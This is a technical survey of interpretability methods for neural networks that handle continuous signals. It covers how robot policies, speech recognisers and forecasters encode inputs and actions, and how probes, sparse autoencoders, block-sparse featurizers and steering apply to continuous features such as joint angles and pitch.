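# Interpreting neural networks that act on continuous signals: robot control, sound, sensors and physical simulation

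## How models handle continuous signals, and the basic tools for looking inside them

Interpretability research studies which quantities a neural network computes between input and output, and which of them affect its behaviour. A network transforms lists of numbers layer by layer, using millions or billions of weights. Because training sets these weights, there is no record of what each one is for. Researchers developed most interpretability methods for large language models, which process and produce tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary that are usually words or pieces of words.

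Many networks process signals other than words. A speech recogniser takes in sound, a forecaster takes in a history of electricity demand, and a weather model takes in temperatures and winds. A robot policy (a model that maps observations to actions) takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs motor commands. These quantities are continuous, meaning that between any two values there is another, and they tend to change smoothly, so each reading mostly repeats the one before. We don't yet know whether tools made for words also work on these signals, and the question matters in practice for robots. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* that classical robotics rests on explicit models of kinematics, dynamics and control, and that methods for interpreting learned policies fall far short of that.

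### How a signal enters a network

Most of these systems, like language models, are transformers. A transformer works on a sequence of positions, each holding one vector. Its attention layers move information between positions, and its feed-forward layers transform each position separately. Engineers therefore have to cut a continuous signal into pieces and turn each piece into a vector before a transformer can process it. Roboticists often call these pieces "tokens", whether or not they come from a vocabulary.

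Models usually receive sound as a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each band of pitches is at each moment. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, a speech recogniser that works from recordings of 16,000 samples per second. A fixed calculation slides a 25-millisecond window along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures 80 frequency bands in each window. Two small convolution layers, which combine neighbouring frames, then halve the frame rate, so each position in the transformer covers 20 milliseconds and a 30-second clip fills 1,500 positions. A spoken word that lasts a third of a second takes up about 17 positions, while the same word in written text would take up one or two. Whisper's encoder processes these frames, and its decoder writes the transcript one text token at a time.

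Forecasting models commonly represent time series in one of two ways. In *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) set out to turn a language model into a forecaster with as few changes as possible. Their model divides each series by the average absolute value of its history and sorts each scaled value into one of a fixed set of equal bins between −15 and +15. The vocabulary has 4,096 entries, two of which are special markers, leaving 4,094 bins for values. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) gives the distance between neighbouring bin centres on the original scale as 30s/(B−1), where s is the average absolute value and B the number of bins. For a power grid whose demand averages 200 megawatts, the bins are about 1.5 megawatts apart. The training loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct bin, so it penalises a near miss as much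 as a distant one, and the model has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. Other forecasters keep the real values and take in patches, which are runs of consecutive readings that each become one vector.

Images also go in as patches, small squares that a vision encoder turns into vectors. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) receive images this way. They are robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models, and they take images and a written instruction and output motor commands. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a 7-billion-parameter VLA that turns each 224-by-224-pixel camera image into 256 patch vectors, which a small projector network maps into the language model's input space.

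The robot's own posture is a much shorter list of numbers, and designers disagree about how to feed it to the model. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the vector of joint angles by a learned matrix to get an input vector. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) uses a small separate network to produce one extra input embedding. π0's successor, *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), rounds off the posture values and writes them into the prompt as text tokens, so the model receives discrete symbols instead of a continuous vector.

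Weather models start from temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at grid points across the globe and at several heights. This signal is already an array of numbers, so the designer mainly has to choose how many grid points to group into one position.

### How an action leaves a robot policy

Models differ more in how they produce outputs than in how they take in inputs, and the output differences matter more for interpretability because many tools work backwards from the output. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes the usual VLA as a vision-language backbone, mostly of two to four billion parameters, with an action head that either emits discrete tokens or generates continuous values. Four output schemes cover most of the models whose internals researchers have studied.

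OpenVLA represents robot actions as binned tokens. At each time step it predicts seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. Each number's range, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, is divided into 256 bins of equal width. The language model's tokenizer had only 100 spare slots, so the bins replace its 256 least-used tokens. The model then generates actions by next-token prediction, as a chatbot generates text.

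This works at low control rates and breaks down at high ones. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) showed why with a toy problem in which a small transformer had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As the sampling rate rose from 25 to 800 steps per curve, with the curves themselves unchanged, the error climbed steeply until the model just repeated its first value. When samples lie close together, each token is nearly the same as the last, so copying already gives a low loss and leaves little to learn from.

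Their remedy, FAST, compresses the motion before turning it into tokens. It takes a chunk, meaning a short run of future actions (one second's worth here), and applies a discrete cosine transform to each action dimension, which rewrites the motion as a sum of slow and fast waves. It then scales and rounds the wave coefficients, which sets most of them to zero, lists the slow waves first, and merges frequent combinations into single tokens with byte-pair encoding, a method also used to build the vocabularies of language models. This shrinks one second of motion from 105 tokens to 29 on DROID, a large dataset of real robot demonstrations, and from 700 to 53 for a two-armed robot folding shirts at 50 commands per second. The VLA π0-FAST outputs its actions in this form. The tokens are harder to interpret, because each one no longer stands for one joint at one moment and its effect is spread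 across the whole chunk. Newer tokenizers learn the code itself from action data, as *ActionPiece* (2026) describes in its overview.

A third scheme outputs numbers directly instead of choosing tokens from a vocabulary. OpenVLA-OFT, Kim and colleagues' variant of OpenVLA, replaces the layer that scores tokens with a small network that maps the last hidden vectors to action values. Training minimises the average absolute error between the predicted and demonstrated actions. The model receives empty placeholder vectors for every action in the chunk and fills them all in a single pass. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop robot tasks, the success rate rose from 76.5% with the original recipe to 97.1%, and the model generated actions 26 times faster. This kind of regression gives one answer per observation, so it can't represent both routes if half the demonstrations go round an obstacle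 on the left and half on the right. A diffusion-based head can represent both, but Kim and colleagues found that regression performed about as well on LIBERO.

Flow matching, the fourth scheme, is related to the diffusion methods that generate images. π0 and π0.5 use it. Most of the network in these models is a vision-language backbone, which processes the images and text. A smaller set of weights, called the action expert, handles only the action positions. In π0 the backbone has three billion parameters and the expert has 300 million. The two form one transformer. At each layer, the action positions can draw on the backbone's vectors through attention, but they pass through their own feed-forward layers. In π0.5 the backbone first generates a short subtask as text, such as "pick up the plate", and the expert then produces the chunk of motor commands for it.

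The expert starts from random noise in the shape of an action chunk and refines it into actions in ten steps. Training mixes a demonstrated chunk A with a noise sample ε as τA + (1−τ)ε, where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all action). Given the mixture and the observation, the expert learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. (The π0 paper prints this target with the opposite sign, which does not fit its update rule.) When the robot runs, each step adds one tenth of the predicted direction to the current chunk.

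For example, one number in the chunk might be a joint's target, with a correct value of 0.6. It starts at −0.4, a value drawn from noise, and after three steps it has reached −0.1. The expert then uses attention to get information about the scene and predicts a direction of 1.0. A tenth of that is added, which moves the number to 0.0, and six more steps bring it to 0.6. In a real chunk the prediction changes from step to step. At the start many actions are still possible, so the best prediction is an average over them, and it becomes more specific as the chunk takes shape. A different noise sample can lead to a different but equally good motion, which is how flow matching handles the obstacle that has two ways round it.

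π0 is also faster than π0-FAST. Pertsch and colleagues found that π0 takes about 100 milliseconds to generate a one-second chunk of actions, while π0-FAST takes about 750 on the same graphics card. π0's backbone runs once per observation, and only the action positions go through the ten steps. A researcher who records activations from the expert therefore gets ten versions of each activation, one per noise level, and has to decide which to study.

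Models therefore differ in how continuous they are. The table adds two at the most continuous end. One is ACT, a small policy without language that *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) uses as an experimental control. The other is Walrus, a transformer that simulates fluids.

| Model | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper | sound, as spectrogram frames | text tokens |
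| Chronos | past values, sorted into bins | bins, turned back into numbers |
| OpenVLA | image patches and text | action tokens, 256 bins per dimension |
| π0.5 | image patches, text, posture as text tokens | a subtask in words, then continuous commands |
| ACT | camera images and joint positions | continuous commands |
| Walrus | physical fields on a grid | the fields a moment later |

### The basic tools

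An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer and position for one input. In a transformer, the most useful activations come from the residual stream, a running vector at each position. Every layer adds its output to this vector, so later layers have access to what earlier ones added.

A feature is an internal variable of the network that represents some property of its input, state or plan, such as whether the speaker has an accent, whether the series has just jumped, or whether the gripper is closed. Much of the field works from the linear representation hypothesis, under which a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the activation's extent along that direction gives the feature's strength. Networks seem to have more features than dimensions, which is possible if the directions overlap. This is called superposition. The overlap does little harm as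 long as few features are active at once, but it means that any single number in an activation usually mixes several properties.

The simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations h for inputs with a known property, such as recordings labelled by accent, and fits a linear model Wh + b that predicts the property from h. If the probe does well on inputs it wasn't fitted on, the activations contain information about the property that a linear model can extract, but the network may or may not use it.

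A probe finds only what its maker thought to ask about. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get a list of features without asking. It is a second, small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, give, with simpler letters, encoding and decoding are

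z = σ(Eh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c.

The matrix E and the offset b turn the activation into a much longer code z. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, either by cutting off negative values or by keeping only the k largest. Each column of D is one dictionary direction, and the reconstruction ĥ adds up the columns whose entries in z are not zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z),

the reconstruction error plus a penalty Ω on codes with many or large active entries, with λ setting the balance. Where σ keeps exactly k entries, the penalty is unnecessary. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, for instance, expands activations of 1,024 numbers into codes of 8,192 entries, of which 64 may be active. The hope is that each entry stands for one property that a person can name.

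Researchers have to intervene in a network to find out what its output depends on. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, record an activation in the reference run and substitute it for the corresponding one in the target run. If the output changes, it depended on the activation they replaced. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded version for speech, (1−α)a + αa′, where a is the original activation, a′ is the reference activation and α sets how much of a′ is mixed in. Ablation is a cruder method in which researchers set the activation to zero and see what stops working.

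Steering changes a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common method takes the average activation over inputs of the wanted kind and subtracts the average over inputs of the unwanted kind. The difference v, scaled by α, is then added to the residual stream h while the model runs, giving h + αv. Aparin and colleagues do this to stop Whisper from transcribing speech that isn't in the audio. Häon and colleagues instead hold chosen units in a VLA's feed-forward layers at a fixed value.

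The logit lens is the tool most closely tied to language. A language model ends with a matrix U that converts the final residual vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies U to the residual vector r at an earlier layer. The result, Ur, shows which token the model would produce if it stopped there, and comparing layers shows how the prediction forms. Häon and colleagues apply the same idea to the weights of a VLA. They use U to score tokens for the vector that each feed-forward unit adds to the residual stream, then pick out units whose top tokens share a theme such as "slow" or "up".

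Each of these tools makes assumptions about tokens. The logit lens needs an output vocabulary with meaningful entries. OpenVLA has one, though a third of a second of its motion may depend on the choice between bin 131 and bin 132. π0-FAST has tokens that stand for fragments of waves, while the action head of OpenVLA-OFT and the expert in π0.5 have no output vocabulary. Probes need a label and a position to read from. A word has a known position, but an accent or a grasp stretches over many, so Glazer and colleagues average Whisper's encoder activations over time before probing them. An SAE treats each position as a separate example and each feature as a direction that is mostly off. This suits a topic better than a pitch or an angle, which always has some value and may lie along a curve that the SAE can only cover with many directions. An SAE's reconstruction error also matters more for continuous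 signals. In OpenVLA a small error can tip an action into the wrong bin, and Grant and colleagues report that inserting an SAE at any layer but the last reduced the robot's success rate to zero. When patching a text model, an experimenter can swap one name for another, keep the rest of the sentence, and measure the change in one token's probability. Two recordings rarely match that closely, so Glazer and colleagues use white noise as their reference. With a robot, the first changed action alters every later camera image. Steering a robot is difficult for a similar reason, because a constant push that would only tilt the choice of a word in text may move an arm steadily off course when added at every control step.

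## Why continuous quantities fit badly into single directions: theory and toy models

The linear representation hypothesis combines two claims, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, pull apart. One is that every feature has a single direction of its own. The other is that an activation is a sum of a few such features:

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

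Each v is a fixed direction and each f is a strength. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. SAEs are built on the assumption that activations have this form.

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" loosely. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes how a network stores a feature from whether a linear map can read it back. The difference matters for probes. Suppose a network lays out a wrist angle θ around a circle. A linear probe can read off cos θ and sin θ perfectly, even though no single direction represents the angle.

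Continuous quantities fit the hypothesis badly for different reasons. The opening of a gripper could lie along one line, with the strength equal to the width in centimetres, but a gripper always has some opening, so the strength is almost never zero and the sum is no longer sparse. An angle doesn't fit on a line because 359° and 1° are neighbours, and a line puts them at opposite ends. Musical pitch rises steadily, but notes an octave apart also sound alike, so a network would need something like a helix to represent both relations.

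Position is a less clear case. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that these models represent places and dates linearly. Two coordinates could therefore be two ordinary features, each with its own direction. Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. They suggest that latitude and longitude might be reducible. A robot arm's position on a tabletop would not be if its positions filled a disc evenly. Near the left edge of the disc, only a narrow range of forward positions is possible, so one coordinate always carries information about the other.

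### The weekday circle and its gaps

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features in language models. They grouped SAE directions that point in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting point clouds for irreducibility. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles in calendar order. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups, respectively.

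They then tested whether two open language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, use these circles to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right. They moved the activation to a different day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer. They also found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday, a hint that the circle might represent time continuously.

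That last finding has not held up well. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) drew a smooth closed curve through the seven weekday averages in Llama-3.1-8B and pushed activations along it at an early layer. The output hardly changed near each weekday and changed fast in between, as if the days were seven separate states. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as far as clock times did. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the circle's plane, along the direction that separates early from late, changed it by one to two hours.

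So the most cited example of a continuous feature in a language model, the weekday circle, is probably seven points. Weekdays are discrete to begin with, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuously varying concepts such as colour to later work. The circle is still useful as geometry because it is the simplest case in which a single direction is not enough.

### Covering a circle with directions

Take points spread evenly around a unit circle, and a dictionary of n evenly spaced directions of which only one may be active at a time. Each direction handles the points within an angle a = π/n on either side. A point at angle φ from its direction has the shadow cos φ along it, and the part left over has length sin φ. The mean squared error is the average of sin²φ between −a and a:

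1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a).

The points have a mean squared length of 1, so this is also the share of variance that the dictionary misses.

| Dictionary | Mean error | Worst error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 directions | 18.2% | 50.0% |
| 8 directions | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| 16 directions | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| 32 directions | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| one two-dimensional block | 0% | 0% |

The errors shrink roughly fourfold each time the number of directions doubles. The more serious problem is that two nearby points can have codes with no active entry in common. With eight directions, a point at 20° activates the direction at 0°, while a point at 25° activates the direction at 45°, both with a strength of 0.94. Nothing in the codes shows that the points are close. This is called tiling. The SAE covers one feature manifold (the curve or surface along which a continuous property lies) with many directions that each respond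 to a small stretch of it.

An SAE could avoid tiling by activating two directions at once. Four directions at right angles can rebuild every point on the circle exactly, since any point lies between two of them. But many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of the activation strengths. This sum averages 1.27 with four directions and would be 1 with a direction for every point. Adding directions therefore keeps lowering the training loss slightly, long after the reconstruction is good enough for any practical purpose.

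### What tiling costs the rest of the dictionary

A dictionary has a fixed number of directions, and the ones that tile a common curve are unavailable for anything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocation. Feature i occurs in a fraction pᵢ of activations and costs a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ directions. With N directions in all, training should find the allocation that minimises

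p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + … , with n₁ + n₂ + … = N.

If every feature is either on or off, one direction per feature removes all the loss that can be removed, so a dictionary of N directions does best by giving one to each of the N most common features. A larger dictionary then always represents more features. A feature that lies on a manifold, such as a curve, is different because even a thousandth direction still lowers the loss a little. If the curve is very common and another feature is very rare, the thousandth direction for the curve can lower the loss more than the first direction for the rare feature.

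Michaud and colleagues assume that feature frequency falls with rank i as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on each manifold falls as n^−β, where n is the number of directions assigned to it. The number of features found then grows in proportion to the dictionary size N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

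Higher-dimensional manifolds can cause this problem because they take far more directions to cover than a circle does. The circle's error in the example above falls as n^−2, which is fast enough to avoid the problem. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres and measured a β of about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. The full pose of a robot's gripper has six dimensions, three for position and three for orientation.

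They also found a strong counterargument. In real networks, a feature's strength varies as well as its value, so the points fill a thick shell instead of a thin one. When they let the radius range from 0.5 to 2, the SAEs stopped improving at about two directions per dimension, one pointing each way along each axis, and did not tile.

A plausible reason is that the SAEs in these tests (the ReLU and JumpReLU types) turn a direction on when the activation's component along it exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a direction is on for angles within 26° of it at radius 1, within 63° at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5, so no threshold picks out the same range of angles at every radius. A top-k SAE compares directions with each other, and the radius doesn't affect that comparison. The reassuring result may therefore not extend to top-k SAEs, the type that Mishra trained on the forecasting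 model Chronos.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether SAEs trained on real networks lose many features to tiling. Nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of most manifolds. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often directions fire in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for a Google language model. But the slopes they measured (−0.57 and −0.74) would give a negative α under their own formula.

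Heavy tiling should leave many directions that point almost the same way as their nearest neighbour. Few such pairs were found in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs trained on language models. In an SAE trained on InceptionV1, an older image classifier, a meaningful fraction of directions had a very close neighbour, though these could also be duplicates. This evidence is weak, but it fits the expectation that tiling affects models of continuous signals more than models of text.

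### How SAEs represent curves in a trained language model

Counting close neighbours is an indirect test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how SAEs represent particular manifolds. In the good outcome, called capture, a small fixed group of directions reconstructs every point on the manifold, and the group is no larger than the dimension of the space that the manifold sits in. Tiling takes two forms. In shattering, different stretches of the manifold activate almost entirely different directions, as in the circle example. In dilution, the sets of active directions overlap heavily, but no small group reconstructs the whole manifold.

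All three outcomes appeared on synthetic data made from known shapes (circles, spheres, tori, helices and others) as the researchers raised the number of directions allowed to be active. Too few active directions gave shattering, too many gave dilution, and about four, from a dictionary of 512, gave the best capture. The best number depends on the data, which is a problem when training an SAE on a real model because one setting has to serve every feature at once.

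They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They tested these on concepts such as temperature, colour, age and year, whose activations form smooth curves or surfaces when projected onto a few dimensions. For each concept they added SAE directions one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The total variance explained levelled off only when the number of directions was well above the dimension of the manifold, which by their definitions puts these SAEs in the dilution regime.

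Plots of each direction's response along the manifold of years show that most SAEs had directions that respond to the last digit, peaking every ten years, and others that carry the decade. The response curves resemble those of neurons in the brain that respond to a limited range of a stimulus. A researcher who examined one such direction alone might label it "years ending in 7" and miss the variable it belongs to. Steering also works less well, because turning up one local direction pushes the activation off the manifold instead of along it. The same would presumably happen with a direction that fires only when a gripper is 30 centimetres above the table.

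Directions that represent the same manifold can sometimes be grouped after training. Engels and colleagues had grouped directions by how similarly they point. Bhalla and colleagues compared that with grouping by firing pattern, using an Ising model from physics to estimate how strongly each pair of units is linked after removing the influence of all the others. Directions that jointly span a manifold fire together and get positive links, while those that shatter it tend not to fire together and get negative links. On three known manifolds, firing patterns recovered the groups but similarity of direction did not. The method also found an unexpected manifold related to measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of grouping a workaround, because directions that respond to several things at once blur the links.

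### Block-sparse featurizers

The alternative is to build the dictionary from small subspaces instead of single directions, so that each feature contributes several numbers instead of one. Engels and colleagues had already rewritten the sum at the start of this section in this way. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds a dictionary learner, the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), on the same assumption. Its simplest version works as follows.

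1. A linear encoder turns the activation h into a long code, z = Eh + b, as in an SAE. There is no cut-off for negative values, so the entries can have either sign.
2. The code is divided in advance into G blocks of equal size, z₁ to z_G, with perhaps three numbers in each.
3. For each block, the BSF computes the norm ‖z_g‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
4. It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms, complete with all their entries, and sets every other block to zero.
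5. The decoder multiplies each surviving block by its own small matrix D_g and adds up the results: ĥ = Σ D_g z_g.

Training minimises the reconstruction error alone. With blocks of size one this is an ordinary top-k SAE, apart from the signs.

The norm of a surviving block indicates how strongly the feature is present, like the strength of an SAE direction, and the position of z_g inside the block gives the feature's value. In the circle example, a block of two directions at right angles encodes the point at 20° as (0.94, 0.34) and the point at 25° as (0.91, 0.42). The same block is active for both, and the codes are close because the points are close. Rotating the two axes changes these numbers without changing the norm or the reconstruction, so the individual entries have no meaning on their own. Fel and colleagues therefore use principal component analysis to find the axes along which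 each block's contributions vary most, and read the values along those axes.

Presence and value separate most cleanly when the feature's values form a shape that surrounds the origin, like a circle. If a gripper's opening were encoded along a line segment centred on zero, the vector for a half-open gripper would have a norm near zero, and the feature would look absent.

Fel and colleagues derive the selection rule from a statistical model. Suppose each feature is absent most of the time and, when present, takes any value in a small ball with equal probability. The most probable code for a noisy activation then minimises half the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each active block, regardless of where in the block the point lies. An ordinary SAE penalises every active direction, so representing a two-dimensional feature fully incurs twice the penalty of approximating it with one nearby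 direction. When the code can use only a few active directions, the solution with the lowest penalty is to tile. On this account, tiling results from the wrong penalty and would persist however well the SAE was trained.

They checked this on synthetic data with 128 features, half straight segments and half curved shapes, with four active in each sample. For each feature, they measured the share of variance (R²) in its true contribution that the best-matching block reproduced. Three versions of the BSF scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 from a calculation using the true subspaces. An SAE scored 0.53, even though they allowed it as many directions as each feature's shape required when scoring it.

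### Where blocks still fail

Much of this work comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, so an outside test is valuable. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, rebuilt the synthetic data at Columbia University and trained the version of the BSF whose blocks have axes at right angles. They gave it generous settings, with 256 blocks for 128 features, three dimensions per block and the correct number of active blocks. The BSF again beat an SAE of equal size, with a mean R² of 0.77 against 0.36. Grouping the SAE's directions after training raised its score to 0.65 at best. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped SAE's score fell to 0.59, while the BSF's stayed at 0.77.

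The BSF's score is well below the one reported by Fel and colleagues, who gave each method's best result from a search over settings. Much of the shortfall comes from features that split across blocks. In ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, each feature either passed an R² of 0.8 with one or two blocks or failed to pass even with eight. Every feature landed in a single block in at least one run, so the method can represent each of them without splitting. Splitting also happened when the features were statistically independent, so correlations in the data can't be the only cause. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four split every feature.

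Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that had split a feature between them. Both blocks began to respond to the feature at about the third pass through the data. Their subspaces grew more alike for a while, then less alike, until they held nearly perpendicular parts of the same shape. The researchers say they don't fully understand why. Perpendicular parts reconstruct a point best when both blocks are active, but the limit on active blocks discourages this.

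Their partial remedy, Tournament Top-K, keeps only the stronger of two blocks when their subspaces overlap and both qualify for a sample. If the overlap grows large enough, the block that has won more of these comparisons keeps the feature permanently. On the data with correlated features, this raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%.

Block size is a harder problem. Real quantities differ in dimension. For example, a gripper's opening has one dimension and its position has three. When every block was the same size, up to three one-dimensional features shared a block. Jerpelea and Ananthram therefore mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but all four of their selection rules failed. The plain rule favored large blocks because their norms are larger. Dividing each norm by its expected value made the rule select small blocks too often. Adding a tunable penalty for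 extra dimensions did no better, nor did switching from top-k selection to thresholds. They calculated that a mixture with each feature in a block of matching size would have a lower loss than equal blocks, but training never reached it. Once a feature has settled in a block during the first passes, moving it would raise the loss for too long.

In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) also find that the starting point matters. Working with DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, they used outlines of objects in photographs to place related directions in the same block before training the featurizer, then to guide its training. In a blind evaluation by language models, image regions that activated the same block shared a specific meaning in 93.4% of comparisons. The figure was 67.9% for a BSF trained with the same object labels but without the prepared start or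 the adaptive weighting. Relying on labels removes part of an SAE's original appeal, which was to find features that nobody had thought to look for. This drawback may be acceptable for robots, since joint sensors supply many labels automatically.

### From toy data to trained networks

Synthetic data can establish causes because the experimenter knows which features exist and can change one condition while keeping the rest fixed. If a method fails to recover a feature, the fault is in the method. This is how Jerpelea and Ananthram showed that blocks split independent features. Synthetic tests cannot show which shapes a trained network contains, how often each occurs or whether the network uses them, and a trained network provides no ground truth to score a method against.

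Fel and colleagues used several substitutes, including a case that earlier researchers had studied closely. InceptionV1 has neurons that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, and SAEs had found further directions that fill the gaps between them. A single BSF block stayed active at every orientation from 0° to 360° and represented the whole family as one closed loop. The loop was more complex than a circle, since only 59% of its variance came from a pattern that repeats every 360°. Another 18% repeated every 180° and 12% every 120°. In a control with a plain circle plus noise of matching strength, each of these extra patterns accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance, so they come from the network.

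Another substitute was to control the input by rendering twelve objects under a simulated sun and moving the sun. The norm of one block in DINOv3 followed the amount of light on the object, whatever the object was. Describing an activation to a set accuracy also took fewer bits with blocks of two to four dimensions than with single directions, and even blocks with room for sixteen dimensions used about three of them on average.

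Splitting also occurs in trained networks. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. A smooth shape in a plot doesn't prove that a variable is continuous, as the weekday circle showed. For a joint angle, the equivalent test would check that intermediate angles produce intermediate activations and that moving an early layer's activations along the curve changes the commanded motion gradually.

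The synthetic data also differ from robot data, in which joint angles are present in every sample and each frame is nearly the same as the one before. Each synthetic feature is present in only about 3% of samples (4 of 128), and the samples are independent. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks will suit language and video poorly. Robot policies take both as input, and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) has since applied BSFs to such policies.

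## Decoding studies: what can be read from activations without changing them

Decoding means predicting a known quantity, such as a gripper's height or a trend's slope, from recorded activations, usually with a linear probe. The network stays unchanged, so the method takes little compute.

### Probes for continuous targets

When the target is a number y, such as the gripper's height, the linear probe becomes a regression. The researcher looks for weights w and an offset b that minimise

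Σ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The penalty λ keeps the weights small. This matters because an activation in OpenVLA has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has as many weights and can easily fit noise. The usual score is R², computed on samples that played no part in the fitting:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

Here ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average target. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse probe has a negative score.

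R² measures errors relative to the spread of the data, so it doesn't give their absolute size. If the gripper's heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, an R² of 0.81 means a typical error of 4.4 centimetres, and 0.99 means an error of 1 centimetre, which is too much for inserting a plug. A typical error of 2 centimetres gives an R² of 0.96 on those heights, but only 0.36 on heights with a standard deviation of 2.5 centimetres.

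### Controls for signals

Neighbouring frames of a signal are nearly identical, so a probe can easily get a high score for the wrong reason. DROID's robots record about 15 frames per second, so an arm moving at 15 centimetres per second shifts by about one centimetre between frames. If a researcher holds out a random tenth of the frames, 99% of the held-out frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A probe with thousands of weights can learn incidental details of an episode, such as a shadow that appeared when the arm was high, which then help it on the held-out frames.

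The remedy is to hold out whole episodes. For speech, that means whole recordings, or every recording of a given speaker. The repetition also means that 10,000 frames from 50 episodes can be closer to 50 independent observations than to 10,000, so error bars that treat every frame as independent are too narrow.

Shuffling the targets shows what score a probe reaches by chance. For smooth signals, a plain shuffle sets this baseline too low because it turns the target into noise, whereas two unrelated signals that both drift slowly can match quite well by accident. Pairing each episode's activations with the targets from another episode is a stricter test because it keeps the targets smooth.

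Fitting the same probe to a network with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the architecture alone. A probe on the raw input helps separate what the network computed from what it passed along. For example, a forecasting network's activations may contain the latest reading because that reading was part of the input.

### Robot policies

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted regression probes to OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. The probes predicted the gripper's position and orientation, as well as the motor commands, from the backbone's activations averaged over token positions. At the best layer, R² ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for position and from 0.53 to 0.99 for orientation. Orientation may have scored lower partly because the regression treated angles as points on a line instead of a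 circle.

π0.5 had the highest average score for position, but its prompt includes the robot's posture, so its activations may just carry that input along. OpenVLA received one image and no joint readings, so its scores are better evidence that a policy infers position from the camera image. Buurmeijer and colleagues held out 10% of the data but do not say whether they kept each episode entirely on one side of the split.

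Motor commands were harder to decode than position, and their decoding scores were about a third lower on DROID than on LIBERO. Human demonstrations on real robots vary more than simulated ones, so part of each command may be impossible to predict from any activation.

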